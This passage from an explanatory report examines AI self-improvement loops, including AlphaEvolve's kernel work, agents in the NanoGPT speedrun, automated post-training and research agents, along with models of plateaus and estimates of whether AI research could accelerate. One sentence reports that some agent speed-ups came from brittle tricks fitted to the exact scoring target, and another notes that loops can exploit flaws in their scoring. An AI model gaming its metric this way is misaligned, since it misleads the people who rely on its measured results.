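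If they are right, the plateaus of these loops measure how much more performance better software can get from one fixed model. AI research also produces better models, and each new one can raise the performance limit of any scaffold built around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains their own model, but they left this out of their experiments because training a model takes so much computing power.

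## AI systems that optimise AI training

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold still runs on the same model. Other loops work on the code that trains models, which is closer to what AI researchers do. If an AI system reduces the compute needed for training, its developers can train a better model on the same computers, and that model may find further reductions. The strength of this feedback depends on how much of the training compute the system can affect, and on whether a better model finds more reductions.

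### AlphaEvolve and a kernel in Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts and gives it to a language model, along with some other attempts and their scores. The model proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database, where it may become a parent later. A new program has to pass small tests before it gets the more demanding ones, so bad proposals use little computing time. AlphaEvolve also worked better with better language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, had gained nothing from larger ones.

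One of the programs it improved was a kernel, a routine that runs directly on the AI chips, which multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%. From these two figures we can work out how much of the training time the kernel took. If it takes a share f of the total and becomes s times as fast, then

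$$\text{saving} = f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, f is 0.053, or about 5%. If "23% faster" means the kernel takes 23% less time, f is about 4%. The 1% is probably rounded too, so the true value of f could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

If the 5% estimate is right, cutting the kernel's runtime to zero would save only 5% of training time, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that. Gains from this kernel must therefore level off however good the improver gets, and the plateau would reflect the kernel's small share of training time, not the difficulty of finding improvements. Larger savings require work on many parts of the system. AlphaEvolve has begun this work by speeding up FlashAttention, another important kernel, by up to 32.5%.

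Gemini models wrote AlphaEvolve's proposals, so an AI system did speed up the training of its successors. But a 1% saving in training time is unlikely to make the next Gemini noticeably better at proposing programs. The saving in researchers' time may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

People also make some of the improvements between runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They began with a small run, investigated why results on held-out measures lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and then started a larger run.

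### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer history of improvements to a single training task. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on held-out web text falls to a fixed level, and the fastest time wins. They can change the model's design, the training method and the code. The record time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 5 minutes by the 12th record, about 3 minutes in January 2025 and 85.56 seconds by the 78th record, in March 2026.

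METR (2026) estimated how much human labour these gains took, using interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimate for each record. Until early 2025, each 1% speed-up cost about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting techniques that others had developed. The cost then rose to about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, and hardly changed while the training time halved. Human progress therefore slowed once and then held steady in proportion to the remaining time, although a 1% gain shrank from 27 seconds at the start of the contest to less than one second by record 78. The contributors said that their skills and tools had improved while good ideas had become harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. METR stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain, and doubts that the steady rate would hold over a wider range.

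In 2025, AI agents had trouble even repeating this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce each of 19 records, starting from the code for the record before it. The agents struggled despite detailed hints, some of which described the improvement in pseudocode.

By 2026, the best agents could find small improvements of their own. METR started six models from record 78 and spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the timings. GPT-5.5 made the starting code about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

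At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because experiments took up 70 to 90% of most budgets and the human rate leaves out computing costs. METR also calculated the budget below which an agent would achieve a larger speed-up than a person. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if a 1% gain costs $10,000 in human labour, and fall below $200 if it costs $1,000.

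The agents' gains flattened as spending rose. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that more spending brings little once it has found those. GPT-5.5, for instance, tried about 650 variants, but most were different combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up, and 60% of Opus 4.8's, came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks that relied on the exact target. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads data, which resembles the changes human contributors often make.

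METR thinks cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the agents' best results much. By July the public record was ahead of both agents, so they had plateaued below what was possible on the task, although some contributors to the record may have used AI themselves. The plateau also depended on the model, since older models gained nothing and newer ones gained 1 to 1.5%.

### Loops that train larger models

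A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, so an agent can test hundreds of ideas. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a much slower loop, run at Amazon, in which four rounds took several weeks. The goal was to improve post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned from large amounts of text, for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. The test was a public logic-puzzle competition.

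In each round, eight coding agents started from the same code, which people had checked. One agent reran the original recipe to measure random variation, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then compared the results and wrote a plan for the next round.

| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
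| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The planning agent then told the agents in the next round to accept a lower internal score if that might raise the leaderboard score. The final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries when Shi and colleagues wrote their paper, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

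Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. It is less surprising given that people had instructed the planning agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The loop also used the leaderboard to decide what to try next, so the model might do slightly worse on new puzzles.

The gain per round fell from two points to one. With only four rounds and such small differences, this could be the start of a plateau or noise. The loop also had little chance to build on itself. Every round began from the original code, and only the plan and its recommended settings carried over. The agents doing the research were separate from the model they trained, so improving Nemotron did not improve their research ability.

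Agents have done much worse at post-training in other experiments. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents post-trained four small base models. On AIME 2025, the competition maths test, the base models averaged 1.7%, and the best agent raised the average to 3.3%. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 29.2%. AIME is only one of several tests, and the developers could put far more work into each model. But the result suggests that the checked code and careful setup in the Amazon experiment mattered a great deal.

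### The same task with successive models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task on which results rose sharply from one model to the next. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

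Opus 4 stopped at a 3-fold improvement on the task, but a model released within a year went about 17 times further. So the level at which one model stops can be a poor guide to how much improvement remains.

Anthropic reported these figures itself and warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. That probably explains much of the contrast with NanoGPT, where agents gained 1.5% on code that contributors had already made about 30 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, since each had the same task. But the improvement came from Anthropic training new models, not from running the loop for longer with Opus 4. The comparison therefore shows what a better model can do in the loop, but not how much AI research by earlier models helped to make it better.

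Anthropic also gave Claude agents the research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

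### Research questions without a score

In all these loops, the agent can use a number to check whether a change has helped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no such number. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

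The persona paper scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing setup. The human authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

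The setup also included a self-improvement loop, in which a separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and the agent revised it. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round. The paper gives the number of rounds as "dozens" in one place and fifteen in another. The reviewer raised many of the same objections that the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though the objections called for a new approach.

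The verifier had no good answer to select, as with STaR on the problems it never solved. Kirgis and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the AI reviewer was a good judge or would have rejected any paper.

More effort by the model did help somewhat, as Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in trial runs with its reasoning mode switched off. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers doubt that more time would have changed the outcome.

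Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were judging. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do this kind of research.

It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, agents could speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper. If progress depends more on choosing the right question and abandoning a bad approach, the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found would limit that speed-up.

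### Whether algorithmic discoveries have sped up

If AI were already making research on algorithms much faster, long-running public records of algorithmic progress should be improving faster too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined seven such series and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The series covered training speed on NanoGPT and on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images), text compression, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress on mixed-integer programming (a kind of planning problem), and the theoretical cost of multiplying very large matrices.

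AI has contributed to two of the seven cases. METR counted five NanoGPT improvements credited to AI, which together were a fairly small share of the progress. On CIFAR-10, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that contest. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of this is credited to AI.

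The matrix series shows how an AI discovery can be real and still leave a record where it was. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. For very large matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as n^ω, where n is the size of the matrix. Applying AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks gives

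$$\omega = \log_4 48 \approx 2.79.$$

The 1969 method gives an upper bound of 2.81 on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent. By 2024 mathematicians had already lowered that bound to 2.371 by other means, so AlphaEvolve's result did not affect the record.

In software security, by contrast, reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 as of early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. METR finds it somewhat puzzling that optimisation has not seen a similar jump. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, or AI may be better suited to that work.

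The flat trend in several of the seven series is weak evidence about returns to AI research, because there is little sign that anyone has put much AI effort into them. NanoGPT is more informative, since people have run many agents on it. Even so, the public record could omit many training improvements, because AI companies have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. METR thinks it quite plausible that these companies are finding improvements at an increasing rate.

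## Plateaus caused by the score and the setup

Some plateaus would appear no matter how large the returns to research were. The score may have a maximum, or the experiment may hold fixed something that must change for the loop to keep improving.

### A score that cannot pass 100%

Suppose a loop starts with a score V₀ between 0 and 1, gains η₁ in the first round and η₂ in the second, and never loses ground. The score can't pass 1, so after any number of rounds T

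$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t \le 1-V_0.$$

At most (1 − V₀)/c rounds can therefore gain c or more, however small c is, so the gains must shrink towards zero. For example, a loop that starts at 60% can have at most 40 rounds that each gain one percentage point or more.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues start from this proof to explain why coding agents level off. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the difficulty of the work, so it would apply equally to a loop whose improver got much better every round. But it doesn't predict where the gains will stop, which could be at 70% or at 100%.

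*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives a typical example. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, started at 81.7% on GSM8K. It reached 93.0% after 50 training steps and 94.6% after 100, then stayed between 94.5% and 94.9% until the run ended at step 250. The first 50 steps closed over 60% of the gap to a perfect score, so no later stretch could have gained as much. The 100% maximum doesn't explain why the model stopped near 95%, though, because it still got about 70 of the 1,319 test problems wrong.

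A capped score can also make large improvements look small. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task, the task length H is about 7 steps when the success rate per step, p, is 90%, 69 steps when p is 99%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The first increase in p is 9 percentage points and the second is only 0.9, but each makes H about ten times as long.

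The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that the model never corrects a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, accuracy per step fell as the models' own earlier errors built up in the text. Larger models still stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, even though nearly all the models got the first step right. A plateau on a capped score is therefore more convincing if the error rate has also stopped falling, as it had in the GSM8K run.

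### Shrinking gains without a limit

A ceiling forces gains to shrink, but shrinking gains don't prove that there is a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their total eventually passes any number. To see this, group the terms after the first two:

$$1+\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)+\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac16+\tfrac17+\tfrac18\right)+\dots$$

Each group adds more than 1/2, and there is no last group, but the total grows very slowly. It passes 5 after 83 rounds and 10 after 12,367.

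In the series g + gq + gq² + …, each gain is the same fraction, q, of the one before. Here the fraction rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and continues toward 1. Estimating q from the first two gains gives 0.5 and a predicted limit of 2, but the actual total passes 2 in the fourth round. Many of the loops described so far ran for only three or four rounds.

The gains in this example eventually fall below any fixed minimum, yet their total grows without limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a loop can avoid levelling off only if its gains stay above some fixed minimum. This doesn't matter for a percentage score, which has a maximum anyway, but it does for measures such as chess ratings or training speed.

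The researchers accept that their proof requires a maximum score. They expect plateaus on open-ended measures too, because a loop can overfit a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors get harder to fix, and a loop can exploit flaws in its scoring. The first two reasons are plausible but unproven. Exploiting such flaws would tend to raise the score without real improvement, which is a different problem from a plateau.

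Real training data can fit both kinds of curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two formulas for how a model's score rises during reinforcement learning. One levels off at a ceiling, and the other has no ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

R is the score, C is the computing power used for training, C_ref is a reference amount, and R₀ and B are constants. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both formulas fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Both predicted maths scores well at up to twice the compute, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably. The formula without a ceiling must eventually fail for a percentage score, but the data didn't show where. So a close fit to a levelling curve isn't enough to establish its ceiling.

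### Coding agents that revise their own work

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured the gains from revision. They gave a coding agent 55 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, with a first attempt and three revisions to fix each bug. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet. Before each revision, it received either no information about its previous attempt, the previous code change, or that change plus a list of the tests it still failed. They ran every combination of bug, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs in all.

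The score was the share of a task's tests that passed. The table gives the average gain in the best score so far. It also gives the share of unfinished runs that improved, calculated from the paper's figures for agents that received test results.

| Revision | Haiku, average gain | Sonnet, average gain | Haiku, unfinished runs that improved | Sonnet, unfinished runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
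| First | 0.097 | 0.156 | 15% | 42% |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.068 | 7% | 36% |
| Third | 0.033 | 0.029 | 9% | 22% |

Sonnet appears to be approaching a ceiling, since each gain is about 0.43 times the one before, but Haiku's third gain is almost as large as its second.

One of the researchers' two reasons for not reading these gains as evidence of a ceiling is that the average includes tasks the agent has already solved, which can only add zeros. Of Sonnet's 275 runs with test results, 113 still had room to improve before the first revision, but only 49 did before the third. Sonnet's average gain fell by about 80% between those revisions, while the share of runs with room to improve that did improve fell by less than half. Much of the apparent slowdown therefore came from running out of unsolved tasks. The remaining decline is uncertain because the samples are small and the remaining tasks were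 probably harder.

Second, the loop stopped as soon as a task passed, and the researchers filled in that task's remaining rounds with a perfect score. Later revisions therefore exist only for tasks the agent had repeatedly failed, so the experiment can't show how gains change from round to round on a fixed set of tasks.

The scoring program nearly caused a plateau. When the researchers tested it on patches known to be correct, it rejected those for 23 of the original 50 tasks. In nine cases, it had used the wrong program to run the project's tests. With that scorer, even a perfect agent would have levelled off at 27 tasks. The researchers repaired the faults they could and replaced tasks that the scorer couldn't handle, which probably made the final set somewhat easier.

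### Human programmers taper off too

The researchers, who all work at the software company OnCorps, also studied 401 AI-assisted coding sessions by the company's engineers. They counted a series of commits (saved sets of changes) less than four hours apart as one session. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added or deleted fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before.

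They compared the AI-assisted sessions with 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, before the company's programmers used AI tools. In the earlier sessions, each commit changed about 86% as much code as the last. This is close to the figure for the AI-assisted sessions, and the margins of error overlap. People tend to make the big changes first and then tidy up, so the tapering in the AI-assisted sessions is not evidence of a limit specific to AI. It also does not imply that software stops improving, since programmers can begin the next session with a new task.

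The comparison doesn't show that people and AI agents slow down for the same reason. The sessions come from different years and different projects, and the number of lines changed measures activity, not improvement. A related measure, the net change in lines divided by all lines added or deleted, was about the same for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, although the stronger model did far better on the benchmark. These measures may be too crude to detect a capability limit.

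The paper is a company preprint, and its authors disclose that they drafted it with substantial AI assistance. They checked the algebra in Lean, which exposed an error in one of their conjectures, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real coding agents.

The paper proposes an experiment, not yet run, that could distinguish a limit on what an agent can do from the ordinary pattern of editing. It would use one fixed model with four scaffolds. The first would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search code, and the fourth could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. The agent would complete every round on every task, even after succeeding, which would remove both problems with the first experiment.

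The researchers would record the gain per round and pass@k. They predict that the first three scaffolds will level off, but at a higher pass@k when a tool makes new tasks solvable. Only an agent that writes its own tools could raise its plateau during a run. Their hypothesis would fail if pass@k were the same for all four scaffolds, or if the gains always tapered as they do for human programmers. Even a clear result would test only whether the scaffold keeps the plateau low for one model on a capped score, and would not measure the returns to AI research.

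### Inputs that the loop does not change

Training experiments have tested the effect of holding several other inputs fixed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores level off. With the model and training data fixed, they fitted a curve that levels off to scores from the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the scores in the second half.

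Yet the ceiling depended on technical details. The program that generated the answers and the program that trained on them rounded numbers differently, so they computed slightly different probabilities from the same model. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on the same maths problems. The training objective and the batch size also moved the ceiling. Other common adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

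The base model also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a larger model in the same study matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Adding more copies of one model may help much less. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 agents based on the two Claude models, there was at least one task that none of them solved, and a majority vote would have failed on 42% of the tasks.

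Sometimes training plateaus because the model makes too few attempts at each problem. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had levelled off after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. Another 56 hours with the same settings raised its maths score only from 61.7 to 62.1. With 512 attempts per problem, the model improved steadily and reached a higher score in less time. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer to learn from is about 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports a similar benefit outside language models, where collecting more data before each update made training less noisy and helped avoid a plateau.

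The training method can also limit how much a model improves. Many methods penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version, called the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the score sometimes levelled off or dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. Replacing the reference with the current model and resetting the optimiser, which controls the size of each update, allowed further gains. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this in a small mathematical example, where replacing the reference every 100 steps kept the reward rising.

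However, adding more of an input doesn't always help. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that could choose not to act. In the original run, about 15 out of 16 groups of attempts provided no training signal because every attempt in the group earned the same reward. Making the attempts more varied reduced this to about 3 out of 16 and gave the model five to ten times as much usable signal. Its best scores hardly changed, so a lack of signal probably didn't cause the plateau.

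The verifier and the problems are inputs too, since true solutions or harder problems restarted a loop's gains in earlier experiments. The improver is also an input, and keeping it fixed can distort an estimate of the returns to research.

### A series of levelling curves

If new inputs keep starting new rounds of gains, progress can continue even though the gains from each one level off. Suppose a new input raises training speed by 50% in its first year, 20% in its second and 10% in its third. Together these gains roughly double the speed, since 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98. If another input of the same kind arrives every three years, speed keeps doubling every three years, and after five inputs it is about 30 times what it was. Progress accelerates if the new inputs arrive more often or bring larger gains.

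Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyse a mathematical version of this. They multiply k levelling curves together:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here x is time, and curve i bends (switches from speeding up to slowing down) at time iα. A curve grows roughly like eˣ well before it bends and is nearly flat well after. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of curves that haven't yet bent. With three curves, the product first grows like e³ˣ, then e²ˣ, then eˣ, and finally levels off. Growth stays steady only if new curves begin about as fast as old ones bend.

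Ge and colleagues applied this idea to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When they fitted a single levelling curve to 15 leading models, the bend fell in June 2025. A second version used one curve for base models, with a bend in November 2024, and another for reasoning, with a bend in June 2026. They presented both versions as plausible alternatives to exponential growth, not as firm forecasts.

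Later results have exceeded the single curve's ceiling. A curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the bend. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated bend, and METR put its horizon at under four hours in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), so the ceiling should have been below about eight hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The version with two curves is harder to rule out, because its second bend came later. Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but measuring them reliably requires long enough tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test may also start to limit the measurement.

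A good fit to past progress is weak evidence about what comes next. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits the history of AI closely by giving each wave of progress its own curve, which eventually levels off. But a model that can add a curve whenever progress resumes will fit almost any rising trend, and it doesn't predict whether another wave will come.

On Anthropic's speed-up task, a better model, which Anthropic had trained outside the loop, restarted the gains. The changes in the training experiments also came from outside the loop, when researchers corrected the rounding error, increased the number of attempts and reset the reference. A plateau on one of these curves shows how quickly the gains from one set of inputs run out. The returns to AI research also depend on how much work it takes to find the next input, and that work was not part of these loops.

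## From a loop's gains to the returns to research

Economists have a standard model of how research turns into progress, and writers on AI have adapted it. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let R be the research input at a given moment. In suitable units, the growth rate of S is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}.$$

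The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software (S) gets better. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When research input grows steadily, r is also the number of times S doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

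Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. When S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but only twice as many researchers are writing them, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If it takes one and a half times as many papers, the same doubled workforce finishes in 25% less time.

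### The same returns with an unchanging improver

Most small loops don't work like this, because the part that finds the improvements changes little or not at all. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of S takes 100 days. If R stays fixed, each later doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

| Who does the research | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
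| AI that improves with S | 1.3 | 85 days | 73 days | 62 days |
| AI that improves with S | 0.7 | 135 days | 181 days | 244 days |
| An unchanging improver | 1.3 | 170 days | 290 days | 495 days |
| An unchanging improver | 0.7 | 269 days | 725 days | 1,950 days |

When r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the last if the improver gets better, and about 1.7 times as long if it doesn't. A loop with an unchanging improver slows down for any r if β is positive. Someone who watched the third loop in the table and wrongly assumed that its improver was getting better would calculate r as about 0.57 instead of 1.3, and would predict that AI research will slow down when it would actually accelerate.

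The slowdown can still be used to estimate β. If the effort per day is constant and each doubling takes 1.7 times as long as the last, β is about 0.77. This is one of the two quantities needed to calculate r. But it is the β of one task, which may be much higher than that of AI research as a whole. For example, speeding up the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved even further can save only a little more of Gemini's training time, while researchers can move on to other parts of the system.

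The model also limits how steeply an unchanging improver's gains should decline. With R fixed, S^β rises by the same amount in every round of equal length. If gains are counted in doublings of S, the third round's gain is therefore at least 58% of the second's, whatever β is, and later ratios are closer to 1. Many small loops slowed faster than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gains from repairing its programs fell by about three-quarters each round, and in Song and colleagues' experiments the generation-verification gap nearly vanished within two to four rounds. The comparison is loose because those results are percentage scores, but declines this steep suggest that the loops ran out of something specific, such as errors the verifier could catch, and that they provide little evidence even about β.

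In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, written for Forethought, Toby Ord expects coding agents to hit a limit of this kind. He argues that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off while its model stays the same.

### What an experiment would need

An experiment can inform estimates of r only if its measure of progress has no maximum and can be translated into research work. A capped score levels off even if the system keeps improving. Elo ratings have no maximum, but as Ord points out, they are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. A chess program can therefore improve at a constant rate in Elo while its strength grows exponentially. Neither measure shows how much more research a better program could do, which r depends on.

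The experiment must also vary the research input by a lot. Suppose people have put 1,000 days of work into a program and an agent adds the equivalent of 10 more, raising total research input by 1%. With λ at 1, the program should get 1.3% better if r is 1.3 and 0.7% better if r is 0.7. That difference of 0.6 percentage points would be hard to tell from noise in most of the experiments described so far. Small loops that start from well-developed code have this problem even when their measurements are good.

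The improver has to get better as a result of the loop's own work, or the experiment can reveal only β and λ. The researchers also need to know how much computing power each stage used, because a loop that runs more experiments every round may keep improving for that reason alone.

| Kind of loop | Measure without a maximum | Research input varied | Improver gets better | Compute recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
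| Repairing an answer | No | Only the number of attempts | No | Number of attempts |
| Training on filtered answers | No | Slightly, through the number of solutions | At solving problems, not at research | Number of solutions |
| Self-play in board games | Yes, Elo ratings | No | At the game, not at research | Chips and training steps |
| Self-made problems | No | No | At writing and solving problems | Proof attempts, in the Lean experiment |
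| Self-generated rewards | No | No | At answering, for a time | Training steps |
| Agents that rewrite their scaffold | No | Only the number of iterations | Partly, since the model is frozen | Hours and cost, in some experiments |
| AlphaEvolve and Gemini's kernel | Yes, running time | No | Barely, through a 1% saving | The saving in training time |
| Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun | Yes, training time | Yes, through spending | No | Spending on models and experiments |

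None of these loops meets all four requirements. The speedrun comes closest, but each agent ran on one model throughout, and making NanoGPT train faster didn't improve that model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a frozen first agent is the best evidence that a loop gains more when the agent making the changes also improves, but the system's scores can't pass 100%, and every agent used the same model.

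A suitable experiment would combine the two. Agents would improve the training of the kind of model they run on, each improved model would take over the research, and separate runs of this loop would have different budgets. The obstacle is cost, because every generation needs its own training run. Small models would be cheaper to train, but today's are poor researchers.

### Estimates from the history of AI

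Because no loop has measured r, researchers have estimated it from the history of software. If research input grows at a steady rate g_R and software at a steady rate g_S, the model gives

$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_R}.$$

Eth and Davidson cite a finding that the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they warn that the assumptions are questionable.

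They put more weight on work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in each field as the input. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The range for computer vision includes the threshold of 1, and computer chess is the only field with a central estimate below it.

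None of these figures describes AI systems improving themselves on fixed hardware, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adjusts the computer vision estimate step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
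| Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates after AI takes over the research. Which side of the threshold the estimate falls on depends on the first adjustment, which doubles r based on a judgement about how much research a more capable model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and the report used 2. If everything else is unchanged, the final estimate is almost exactly 1 with a multiplier of 1.7, 1.5 with a multiplier of 2.5, and 0.6 without the adjustment.

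### Doubts about the data

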